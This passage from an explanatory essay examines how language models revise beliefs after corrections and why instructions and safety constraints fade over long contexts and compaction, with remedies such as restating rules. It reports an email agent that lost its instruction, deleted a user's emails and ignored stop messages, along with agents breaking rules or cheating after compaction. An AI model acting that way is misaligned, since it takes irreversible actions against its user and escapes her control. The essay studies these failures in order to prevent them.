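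The simplest alternative is credibility-limited revision. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, assume a set C of credible sentences and define a new operation ∘ in terms of ordinary AGM revision ∗:

- If p is in C, then K ∘ p = K ∗ p.
- Otherwise, K ∘ p = K.

One way to choose C is to start with core beliefs the agent won't give up and count a sentence as credible if it is consistent with them.

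*System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) adds a middle level, at which the agent doesn't accept the claim but gives up the belief that contradicts it. A model that treated the programmer's correction this way wouldn't believe that either name was correct, and could check the installed version before writing any code. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (2019) similarly sorts claims into credible, allowable and rejected ones.

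An agent can also accept part of a claim. *Selective revision* (Fermé and Hansson, 1999) uses a function f to pick out the acceptable part of a claim p, and the agent revises its beliefs K by that part: K ∘ p = K ∗ f(p). Garapa repeats the paper's example of a girl who reports that a dinosaur broke her grandmother's vase. Her parent will probably believe that the vase is broken but reject the part about the dinosaur.

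A refused claim can also become credible when more information comes with it. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) gives the example of someone who hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles. They find this incredible until they learn that the king visited a local school that day. The two claims together are credible, although the first alone is not. Many earlier theories rule this out by requiring that whatever follows from a credible sentence is also credible. By the same reasoning, a correction that cites the pandas release notes may deserve acceptance even when the same correction without a source does not.

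### When training has the better evidence

A trained belief may rest on thousands of independent reports, while a correction is often one person's word. In the earlier calculation for an ideal reasoner, a source that is right 90% of the time and seldom makes the same mistake twice adds about 6.8 to the log odds of the new answer. That is enough to overturn a trained belief held at 99 to 1, but if the belief is held at 10,000 to 1, the new answer reaches a probability of only 8%.

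A claim that repeats a common misconception deserves less weight. If half of the source's mistakes are this particular wrong answer, the claim contributes only about +2.9, and the model should keep even the 99-to-1 belief.

But a large amount of evidence can mislead if the world has changed. A million files that call `applymap`, all written before version 2.1.0, are strong evidence about the old name but almost no evidence about whether the developers later changed it. A model therefore has much better reason to resist the correction "you were wrong" than "this has changed since your training".

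New information about an unchanged situation calls for revision, while news that the situation has changed calls for an update. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If she learns that it holds a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If she instead learns that someone has since put a book there, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may have been there already.

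*Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes the idea behind the second result, which is to update each possibility separately. If the table held a book, it still holds only a book, and if it held a magazine, it now holds both. Nothing rules out the second possibility, so the magazine may still be there.

The listener can't always tell which operation is appropriate. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* describes a reasoner who must give up the belief that a bird has a broken wing. The wing may have healed, or the belief may have been wrong all along.

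A good correction removes this ambiguity by including a version or a date, which keeps the truth of the sentence from changing later. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* points out that revision needs only sentences whose truth doesn't change, so it works even when the world does change.

### Models that accept too much

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested whether models resist evidence that they have good reason to doubt. They took 203 medical questions that ask a model to compare a treatment with an alternative, using reports of about two clinical trials per question on average. In both the questions and the reports, they replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. This produced 809 usable items.

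Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B, had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or whether this was uncertain. Without the reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the substitutes than for the real treatments, but with the reports they gave largely the same answers for both.

One prompt told the models to be sceptical and to lean toward "uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible. Even then, the substitutes raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. For toxic substances, up to 80% of outputs showed no sign that the model had noticed anything wrong. A check of 1,600 outputs from the whole experiment found no refusals. When a model did notice a problem, it often explained it away, as in one response suggesting that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly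 absorbable material.

Mo and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to distinguish medical treatments from everyday objects, and applied it to each mention of "toaster" in the altered trial reports. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified the toaster as a treatment. The shift was incomplete when they scattered the word through random sentences from other trials, so medical language alone doesn't explain it.

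They interpret this as a rapid loss of the model's original knowledge, which seems too strong. The weights haven't changed, and the probe may only be detecting that these reports use "toaster" as the name of a treatment. The main questions are also ambiguous because they are worded to be answered given the trial reports, so a model can answer "higher" without believing that toasters heal people.

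Garapa draws a similar distinction in the vase example. The parent should reject the claim that a dinosaur broke the vase but accept that the daughter said so. A careful medical answer would likewise report the claims in the trials and add that a toaster is not a treatment. The models rarely added this caveat, which is the more worrying result.

Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. In one, a separate model flagged implausible evidence. In the other, the model first answered from its own knowledge and then received that answer alongside the reports. Both remedies made the models slightly more cautious, but the models still tended to follow the evidence. The researchers also tested three models fine-tuned on medical text. Only one, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, could read long enough prompts and follow the instructions consistently, and it was no more sensitive to the substitutions.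 Many current models evidently need to get better at rejecting bad corrections, although the experiment didn't test whether models later return to their trained beliefs.

### Dropping a correction after accepting it

One could defend reversion as a safeguard against this credulity. If a model accepts too many claims, perhaps it is better that some of them later lose their effect.

When a correction arrives, the model can already consider how reliable the source is, how plausible the claim is and how strong its trained belief is. If these justify refusing the correction, the model should refuse it then, and preferably tell the user. If they don't, unrelated text later in the context, such as an essay about plant cells, gives the model no reason to return to the trained belief.

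This holds even in the theories that give up Success. Let K contain the accepted correction c, and let x be a later sentence that contradicts nothing in K. The agent has four options:

- It refuses x. Then K stays the same.
- It accepts x. By Vacuity, it adds x and removes nothing.
- It only gives up ¬x. But K doesn't contain ¬x, so there is nothing to give up.
- It accepts a part of x, f(x), that follows from x. K can't contain ¬f(x), because it would then also contain ¬x. So the agent again adds something and removes nothing.

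In every case the agent still believes c. Hansson and colleagues state the general principle for credibility-limited revision as a postulate called consistent expansion, which says that if an agent gives up any of its beliefs, its new beliefs must contradict its old ones. So however sceptical an agent is about new claims, it may not drop one it has accepted just because neutral text followed.

One reasonable objection is that real reasoners, unlike ideal ones, can notice a problem late. A model might accept `mapcells`, think about it again and realise that no such method exists. It would then be right to change its answer even without new evidence. But the change would come from reconsidering the claim, and a long stretch of filler doesn't make the model reconsider it.

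The other objection is that models probably return first to their strongest trained beliefs, which are more often true, so the corrections that fade would tend to be the worse ones. This may well be right on average. But a model could instead use the strength of its trained belief to reject those corrections at the start. Fading is also most harmful for corrections like the programmer's, where the trained belief is strong only because so much of the training data is old.

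### Whether old corrections should fade

The best argument for some decay is that the world changes. An old report is weaker evidence about the present than a new one, even if nobody has contradicted it.

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, worked out how an ideal observer should discount old evidence about which of two alternatives is currently true. The discount depends on H, the probability at each step that the truth switches to the other alternative. If a step brings no new evidence, their rule is equivalent to:

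new probability = (1 − H) × old probability + H × (1 − old probability)

Earlier evidence keeps its full weight if H, the chance of a switch in each period, is 0, and becomes irrelevant after one period if H is 0.5. Suppose a model gives the name `map` a probability of 89%, and the developers have a 1% chance each month of switching between the two names. Without further news, the probability should fall to about 81% after a year and 53% after ten years.

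For any H below 0.5, the probability approaches 50% but never crosses it, so the observer becomes unsure without coming to prefer the old answer. This kind of discounting therefore can't justify the drop in the first pandas calculation, where the probability of `map` fell from 89% to 28%.

The result assumes that switches in both directions are equally likely. If the truth tends to return to its earlier state, the model's belief should too. For example, if a user tells a model on Monday that a colleague is handling releases this week, the model should go back to naming the usual release manager the following month. But it should keep using the new name of a renamed method, since developers seldom restore a name they have removed.

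The right discount also depends on the subject. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained systems to predict how long a fact stays true, then lowered a question-answering model's confidence once that time had passed. The test questions had answers that can change over time, and 48% of those answers had changed between 2018 and 2021. The systems predicted the duration to within three years for 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for a simple average, and cut the error in the models' confidence by 50% to 60%.

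Zhang and Choi applied this discount to what models had learned in training. The discount matters most for trained beliefs here, because the training data is usually older than the correction. If age alone weakens a claim about current pandas, it should weaken the trained belief in `applymap` before it weakens the correction to `map`.

Token count is a poor measure of how much time has passed or whether the subject has changed. An agent can read 100,000 tokens in minutes, and pandas is very unlikely to change in that time. A programmer may also return to a conversation after a year without having added any tokens. The amount of text is a better guide for facts about the work, such as which tests fail, because each new page of code may change those facts. Even then, the relevant quantity is the number of edits to the code, because an equally long essay should not affect the tests.

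An observer often has to estimate the rate of change as well. Kilpatrick, Eissa and colleagues (2019) model this problem formally in *Hierarchical inference interactions in dynamic environments*. People can make such estimates to some extent. In an experiment by Glaze and colleagues, participants judged which of two sources had produced each new signal, and the source switched at different rates in different blocks. The switching rates that best explained their choices correlated with the true rates at 0.72. A language model that discounted corrections rationally should likewise stop relying on a correction about a sports team's line-up sooner than one about the name of a method, because line-ups change more often, regardless of how much text followed either correction.

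### Deciding in a particular case

Four questions help to decide whether a return to the trained belief is right:

1. Who issued the correction? Compare how reliable the source is on this subject with how well supported the trained belief is. If the source is too weak, the model should object or check immediately. The pandas release notes should outweigh any number of older files.
2. Is it a fact, a stipulation or a fiction? Evidence can refute a fact. A stipulation, such as "in this project, call the helper `each_cell`", needs only someone entitled to decide. A fiction holds inside the story, and the trained answer is right again outside it.
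3. Can it expire? If so, the correction should name the date, version or event that ends it. The rename applies from pandas 2.1.0 onward, and no amount of text changes that.
4. What should overturn it? For `map`, good reasons include finding that the project uses a version older than 2.1.0, or a later correction from an equally reliable source. If the model returns to `applymap` and nothing of this kind has happened, treat the return as a failure.

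## What this means for instructions and safety constraints

Suppose the programmer also tells the model never to touch the production database, which holds the customers' data. Unlike a correction such as "the method is now `map`", which is true or false, this is an instruction that the model can only follow or break.

Evidence can justify a return to `applymap`, but no log file can show that the instruction to leave the database alone is false. Wang and colleagues define such instructions as requirements on how a model carries out a task, which stay in force until the user revises or revokes them or their scope ends. A model can complete the task without following them. It could finish converting the pandas code whether or not it left the database alone, so the finished code doesn't show that it followed the instruction.

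A single failure can also do more harm. When the model writes `applymap`, the program stops with an error and the programmer fixes it, but a deleted database may be impossible to restore. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the instruction at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 39% chance of breaking it at least once in 500 steps.

An instruction has to compete with training, just as a correction to a belief does. Training gives a model habits as well as beliefs, and an instruction often requires the model to act against one. The trained term in the log odds then favours the habit, and the instruction has to outweigh it. Instructions can also lose influence as a conversation grows, as Li and colleagues found with system prompts. A model may break an instruction even when it can restate it accurately, as models did in DriftBench, a benchmark cited in *Dead text or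 binding clause?* (2026).

### Eight rules in a debugging session

Rules that require something may last longer than rules that forbid something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this with 12 models from eight providers. Each model helped a user investigate a simulated server failure, and at turn 2 it read a policy file with eight rules. Three rules required it to begin every reply with "STATUS:", end with an audit tag, and include an incident number. The other five banned bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person, and the word "however".

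The user then repeatedly asked the model to continue the investigation. At a chosen point between turns 5 and 25, the user requested a detailed summary of the incident, and Gamage checked it against all eight rules with simple text searches. The 4,416 trials came in three versions: the plain conversation, one with about 10,000 added tokens describing cloud tools the task didn't need, and one with neutral padding in place of those descriptions.

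Results for individual rules exist for only four models. In the plain version, Mistral Large 3 followed some of them in these shares of trials:

| Turn | No bullet points | No code blocks | No headers | Incident number | Audit tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 73% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 16 | 33% | 77% | 93% | 100% | 93% |
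| 20 | 27% | 80% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| 25 | 20% | 53% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral also began every summary with "STATUS:". Compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, but every summary included the incident number. Someone who monitored only the required items would have missed the decline.

Google's Gemma 4 31B hardly changed, breaking a rule in two of 363 trials, both times by using bullet points. Qwen 3.5 followed the bullet-point ban in 60% of trials at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25, but it also left out the audit tag in most trials at every depth. NVIDIA's Nemotron 120B did not decline steadily on the bullet-point ban, and it followed the rules that required an action better late in the conversation than at turn 5.

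The contrast between required and forbidden behaviour is therefore less general than the paper's title suggests. Mistral followed three of the five bans in at least 87% of the plain trials at every depth, and most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. In Gamage's data, the share of summaries that broke at least one rule rose between turn 5 and turn 25 of the plain version for seven of the 12 models, fell for three and stayed the same for two. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial from the start, so its failures aren't evidence of decay.

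Bullet points may be the strongest of the five habits. Anthropic's April 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in *System Prompts*, restricts them in several sentences, which suggests the model tends to use them. The word "however" might rarely appear in an incident report anyway. Gamage never ran the task without the rules, so we can't tell how often each model would have broken each ban by default. Knowing that default rate is as important for a rule as knowing the trained answer is for a correction.

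### Why a ban might fade sooner

A plausible explanation is that a ban has to suppress a trained default in every reply, while each use of a required phrase reinforces it. By turn 16, Mistral's context contains many earlier replies that begin with "STATUS:", and each is a recent example to copy. A reply without bullet points is a much less distinctive example. Once the model has used bullet points, it also has examples of breaking the ban to copy. This is an inference from the pattern of results. Gamage also discusses it but considers dilution the main cause of the decline.

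Two findings support the inference. In the first, Wang and colleagues tested a crude form of compaction that keeps only the last five turns. It preserved 17.5% of the instructions that were in real coding tasks from the start, but at most 0.4% of those the researchers had inserted into finished transcripts. Agents in the real sessions had sometimes restated an instruction while they worked, so a copy could survive in the last five turns. An agent can evidently renew an instruction by writing it out, even one that leaves no trace in the finished work.

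Gamage's data give another reason to doubt that dilution is the main cause. If it were, adding 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions should have made Mistral worse at following the bullet-point ban. The extra tokens lowered its compliance from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but from turn 10 onward compliance was never lower with them than without them. Qwen's results fit dilution better, since the tool descriptions cut its compliance from 60% to 10% at turn 5 and kept it below 15% after that.

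Gamage didn't measure attention, which the commercial services don't expose. Gamage tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B with neutral padding, which can separate the effect of length from that of content. Padding accounted for 38% of the extra failures that the tool descriptions caused in Gemini and none of those in Llama, so the content of the descriptions mattered more than their length. Neither model has results for individual rules, so this control can't explain the bullet points. A better test would be to remove both the bullet points and the required phrases from the earlier replies while keeping the replies the same length. If the required phrases then faded too, renewal was probably the reason they had lasted.

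The largest extrapolation is from formatting rules to safety rules. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" and "never disclose internal server names" have the same structure, because both suppress something the model would naturally produce. But the model's tendencies to use bullet points and to disclose server names may differ greatly in strength, and safety training may already discourage the disclosure. Safety rules could therefore fade more slowly than the bullet-point ban or not at all, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

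A broader test confirms that models follow rules less reliably as a conversation goes on, but not that this happens faster with bans. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected 1,446 rules from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and kept only those that models usually break when not told to follow them. Eleven models then answered everyday questions for 50 turns. With one rule given at the start, accuracy fell by 26% on average. It fell by at most 12% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The test software dropped the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context, so in some cases the model may have broken the rule because it was no longer in the context.

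When the user replaced the rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its original level and then fell faster than before. The recovery is good evidence that the models hadn't lost their general ability to follow rules. It doesn't show whether the earlier decline came from dilution or from the models' own earlier violations, because the new rule was closer to the request and had not yet been violated.

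### A safe number of turns

Gamage summarises the decline in one number, the Safe Turn Depth, which is the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. Let c₁ be the compliance at t₁, the last tested turn above 50%, and c₂ the compliance at t₂, the first one below. A straight line between them gives:

Safe Turn Depth = t₁ + (c₁ − 0.5) / (c₁ − c₂) × (t₂ − t₁)

Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban was 53.3% at turn 10 and 36.7% at turn 13. Linear interpolation therefore puts the drop to 50% at 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 10.6 turns, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 16.7 turns. Gamage gives 7.1 turns for Qwen, but that figure fits only the plain version. The definition uses the version with tool descriptions, where Qwen's compliance was already down to 10% by turn 5.

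A point at which the model breaks the rule half the time is too lenient to be called "safe". Mistral had already broken the rule in 27% of plain trials by turn 5. The programmer with a production database needs a far stricter threshold, and 30 trials per depth are too few to check one, because even 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%.

The data give little support for converting the result from turns into tokens. Mistral crossed 50% at the same turn with and without the 10,000 extra tokens, which would be unlikely if the limit were a fixed number of tokens. Gamage suggests the conversion, which gives about 15,000 tokens for Mistral, because turns vary in length.

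### Refusals that rise and fall

Gamage's rules existed only in the context. Long contexts can also disturb refusals that usually come from training, such as a model's refusal to help with fraud. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which an agent has simulated tools, such as ones for searching the web and posting messages. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, mostly random tokens, and counted refusals.

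| Model | Refusals as random padding grew |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high, up to 150,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's limit of 128,000 tokens |

The paper's figures for Grok's refusal rate are inconsistent. The rate falls to about 10% at 200,000 tokens in the abstract, but drops by half in the main text.

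Grok refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but this didn't make it more dangerous, because it could no longer do the work. Its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its score on harmless tasks halved, so the extra refusals may reflect confusion about the prompt rather than greater caution. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them.

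Some refusals also came only after the agent had used a tool. These refusals count in the agent's favour, although the agent may already have gathered information for the harmful task.

Random tokens are an unusual context, and Hadeliya and colleagues couldn't separate the models' behaviour from the effects of any safety filters the providers ran. All four models are from 2025. The experiment is still good evidence against a simple rule that long contexts weaken refusals, because refusals both increased and decreased even though the random text contained no argument for helping with fraud.

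### Where a constraint is kept

The most important distinction is whether a constraint exists only in the context or also in the weights. If it exists only in the context, a trained default can override it, as happened with the bullet-point ban. Accumulated context can also override a constraint trained into the weights, much as models changed their answers after long debates in experiments by Geng and colleagues.

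Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a company gives its model two rules, and each adds +6 to the log odds of the permitted behaviour. One bans emails to outsiders, which the model would otherwise send readily, so its trained term is −3. The other bans disclosing customers' social security numbers, which training already discourages, so its trained term is +3. The table shows the probability that the model does what the rule requires:

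| Rule | Rule in the context | Rule lost | Rule lost, and the conversation adds −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emails to outsiders | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |
| No disclosure of social security numbers | 99.99% | 95% | 27% |

The model still follows the second rule when it is no longer in the context, but not under strong pressure against it in the conversation. If the rule were still in the context, the model would follow it with 99.3% probability under the same pressure. Important safety rules are therefore worth stating even when training already covers them.

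Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the difference between the first two columns in an experiment. Chen gave seven models rules of both kinds and then requests that would break them. Five rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on external email. Four were safety norms that models also learn in training, such as not deleting production data. While the rules were visible, no model broke them. After the software compacted the conversation, violations rose by 50 percentage points for the company policies and 6 for the safety norms.

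Most of this happens because the rule is missing from the summary. For 81 episodes with compaction, Chen had three judge models decide whether the summary still contained the rule. The agents never broke the rule in the 18 episodes where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 40% of the 63 where the summary left it out. Some of the apparent differences between agents came from their summaries. GLM-5.1 broke company policies in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

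Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use. The study also covered only four safety norms, and violations rose by 14 points for deleting production data but not at all for disclosing a social security number. The programmer's instruction about the database could therefore depend more on the context than it seems, even though a well-trained model should be careful with production data anyway.

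Rules in the context and trained constraints need tests with different baselines, and a model could pass one test and fail the other. The baseline for a rule in the context is what the model does by default when the rule is removed. For a trained constraint, it is the model's response to a harmful request in an otherwise empty context, which a tester can compare with its response after adding a long conversation.

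### An agent that lost its instruction

In February 2026, a rule held only in an AI agent's context failed. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected the agent, OpenClaw, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (account reproduced in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which, she wrote, lost the instruction. The agent then began deleting emails.

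Yue sent messages telling the agent to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was on. Compaction doesn't explain why it carried on, because those messages were new. Perhaps the software didn't pass them to the model in the middle of a series of commands, but the published screenshots don't show whether it did. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the compaction explanation to Yue, and no independent analysis of the agent's logs seems to be public. The explanation is plausible, since Wang and colleagues reproduced the same kind of failure in their simulated inbox.

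Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). It is easy to make because a test on a small inbox can show that an agent obeys an instruction it can read, but not that the instruction will still be in its context after 100,000 tokens.

Instructions about what not to do seem especially easy to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user requirements. Compaction dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Language models classified the requirements and judged which were lost. A second judge put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the types of requirement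 is too large for that uncertainty to explain.

Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can often recover its goal by rereading the files it has written, whereas a ban may appear only in the conversation. This resembles the difference between required phrases and bans in Gamage's work. In both cases, the required behaviour leaves something the model can read later, although the mechanism is different.

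Losing a rule doesn't always cause a violation. On a benchmark that asks agents to rebuild a program without copying the original, the first summary of an agent's context omitted about one of the three anti-cheating rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. But the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they began.

### What developers report

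OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal thoughts, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The weights don't change during a conversation, so "degrade" here means that the training has less influence on the replies. OpenAI did not report how often this happens.

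The Decoder later reported OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further gains in long single conversations, with safe responses improving by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the rates before and after, these percentages don't show how often the safeguards still fail.

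Besides resistance to a long context, some of these tests measure whether the model can use the conversation to recognise danger. In these tests, an ordinary-looking request becomes worrying only in light of earlier messages, so a safeguard that ignored the context would fail. OpenAI needs a model that becomes more careful after earlier warning signs but doesn't become less careful because of the conversation's length or tone.

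In its published prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says it may add a reminder to the end of a user's message to help the model remember its instructions over long conversations. This shows that the company considered the risk of forgetting worth a standing safeguard, but it doesn't show how often the model forgets.

Long-running agents have the same problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI published no figures for the improvement. The approach is promising because it changes the weights to help the model remember rules that exist only in the context. Developers can't train a model in advance on every company's spending limit, but they can train it to keep following whatever limit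 it has read.

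## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

When the model goes back to writing `applymap`, the programmer first has to find out why. If the correction is missing from the text the model received, rewording won't help until the software restores it. If repeating the correction directly before the request makes the model write `map` again, the correction had probably lost influence. Otherwise the cause is old text or a strong trained belief, and repeating the request without the old text shows which.

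A remedy for one cause may have no effect on another. Starting a new chat, for example, removes old code from the context but does not change the model's weights.

### Restating a correction that has lost influence

Repeating the correction directly before the request gives the model more relevant text to attend to and removes the distance between the correction and its use. It doesn't shorten the context, and at best it makes the correction as effective as it was when first given.

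The best evidence for restating comes from an October 2026 experiment on keeping count. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had already seen. The count was right in all 8,000 steps of 20 runs, but it went wrong in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text preceded every message.

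Serval then tested reminders in shorter runs of 200 steps, always with the irrelevant block:

| Added to the irrelevant block | Runs with a wrong count | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder, at every step | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| The correct count once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| The correct count at every step | 0 of 20 | 0% |

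The single reminder came too late to prevent the first error, but the count recovered for at least five steps in eight of the 15 runs. Four of those eight later went wrong again. In five other runs the count never recovered, because the model kept counting from its last wrong number. Another test confirmed that the model relies heavily on its earlier lines. When Serval added 10 to one of the model's counts, the error persisted in all 20 runs without a reminder. With a reminder at every step, the count was right again within two steps.

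A running count isn't a trained belief, and the software that supplied the reminders always had the right number. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the influence of earlier text than about the influence of training. It still gives a good reason to restate a correction before errors accumulate, since a single reminder afterward has to compete with every wrong line the model has already written.

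The reminder added only about 17 tokens to a prompt of roughly 6,650. Longer reminders caused errors. When Serval repeated the full rules of the task before every step, the model made a mistake about whether it had already seen a code within the first 25 steps in all eight runs, and it lost count in six of them. A list of the codes already seen helped the model recognise repeats but made it lose count in all 20 runs. It is therefore safer for the programmer to put "the method is now `map`" before each request than to repeat the whole project policy.

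*Drift No More?* (2025) also supports reminders. In rewriting tasks and simulated service conversations, models' drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal reduced it. The small pilot by He and colleagues, which varied the position of the scene, is only weak evidence against reminders.

If the model writes `applymap` immediately after a fresh copy of the correction, more copies are unlikely to help much. The programmer should instead check whether the cause is old text in the context or a strong trained belief.

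### How often to restate

Gamage recommends repeating a rule at least every 10 turns for Mistral Large 3 and every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5. Gamage claims in the abstract that this restores compliance, but reports no test of it in the paper. The intervals come from the models' Safe Turn Depths, the turns at which compliance with a ban on bullet points fell to 50%.

Even if repetition works as hoped, these intervals are too long. The models read the rules at turn 2, so a Safe Turn Depth of 10.6 means compliance fell to 50% only 8.6 turns later. If the software waited 10 turns, it would repeat the rule at turn 12, when Mistral's compliance, estimated by interpolation, is about 42%. For Qwen, the estimate after a 7-turn wait is about 41%.

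| | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Turn Depth | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| 95% confidence interval | 5.0 to 16.7 | 5.0 to 10.5 |
| Turns between reading the rule and 50% compliance | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| The same at the low end of the interval | 3 | 3 |
| Measured compliance at turn 5 | 73% | 60% |

These figures, read cautiously, give an interval of at most three turns for both models. Even that may be too long, because Gamage tested nothing earlier than turn 5 and the method can't produce a lower estimate. The method also allows far too many failures, as the compliance rates at turn 5 show.

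A better starting point is the failure rate the programmer can accept. The programmer can then test several gaps between the correction and the request and choose the longest one that meets that target. Showing with 95% confidence that a gap's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. Most people will find it easier to have the software insert the correction before every request that could depend on it.

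A gap measured near the start of a session might also be too long near the end, because compliance fell faster after a late rule change in the tests by Canaverde and colleagues.

### Raising attention to the correction

Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also change its attention. The simplest method adds a number to the attention scores of the correction's tokens, so they keep a larger share of the attention as the context grows.

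Xiang tried boosts that grow with the logarithm of context length. A boost at half the strength needed to offset dilution raised Pythia-160m's perplexity by only 2.6% and still slowed the fading of the prompt's trace. The decay exponent in the last layer fell from 0.65 to 0.48.

The half-strength boost also made models more often follow an instruction to answer only in French. When they wrote 2,048 tokens without interruption, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. For the 1.5B version, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost.

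But the models also began to write about the instruction. In the 1.5B model, the share of outputs that discussed it in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In eight-turn conversations with natural endings, the extra echoing of the instruction was mostly in the first reply, but the benefit was also smaller. The share of conversations entirely in French rose from 78% to 84% with a weak boost and 91% with a stronger one. With 32 conversations per condition, these differences could be due to chance.

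A constant boost of the same average size worked about as well as one that grew with the context, and it caused less echoing in the long outputs, so users can start with the constant boost. The boost may be too strong if the model mentions the new method name in replies unrelated to pandas.

Steering bypasses attention and adds a push directly to the model's internal state. *DIAL* (2026) trained such a push and applied it at every token in ten-turn conversations in which the model had to keep expressing a concept. At the tenth turn, steering scored 0.75, compared with 0.25 for an instruction given only in the first turn. The effect still weakened over the conversation: the score for the concept itself fell from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10. A constant push probably suits a style or topic better than a method name, which matters in only a few lines of code.

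### Removing the old answer

If old code is the cause, removing the outdated name is more reliable than telling the model not to use it. A search-and-replace can change every `applymap` in the project files to `map` without involving the model. The old name may still appear in earlier replies and error messages in the conversation. The programmer can tell the model to disregard those, have it redo the work from a clean statement of the task, or start a new session.

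*Clarification Is Not Correction* tested an explicit rollback. After a user clarified an ambiguous request, the prompt told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the score for leftover assumptions fell from 0.100 to zero.

A separate test compared ways of handling the ambiguity from the beginning:

| Policy | Committed to a wrong interpretation | Leftover assumptions |
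|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List the assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask the user first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Ask first, then write the answer anew from the clarified request | 0% | 0 |

These results are good, but the tests were small. The paper's interventions had 200 trials in total, and the zero scores reflect only what the judge model could detect in the final text. Ding found that labelling a statement as a mistake in advance left most of its effect on the next word intact, so a rollback instruction may leave an influence that such a judge would miss.

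A fresh session removes that influence because the old text is no longer there. Replacing a model's earlier replies with filler worked in a similar way for Huang and colleagues. A fresh session also discards everything useful in the conversation, so the programmer has to write a starting note with the task, the correction and the current state of the files.

Such a note can present a guess as a fact. When *Clarification Is Not Correction* had models maintain a written record of a single current understanding of the task, the score for leftover assumptions rose from 0.177 to 0.295. The score was much higher, at 1.029, when models listed several interpretations, apparently because nothing removed the ones the user had ruled out. A starting note should therefore leave out rejected interpretations and mark what is still undecided. If `applymap` appears even in a clean session, the old text was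 not the main cause.

### Carrying a correction through compaction

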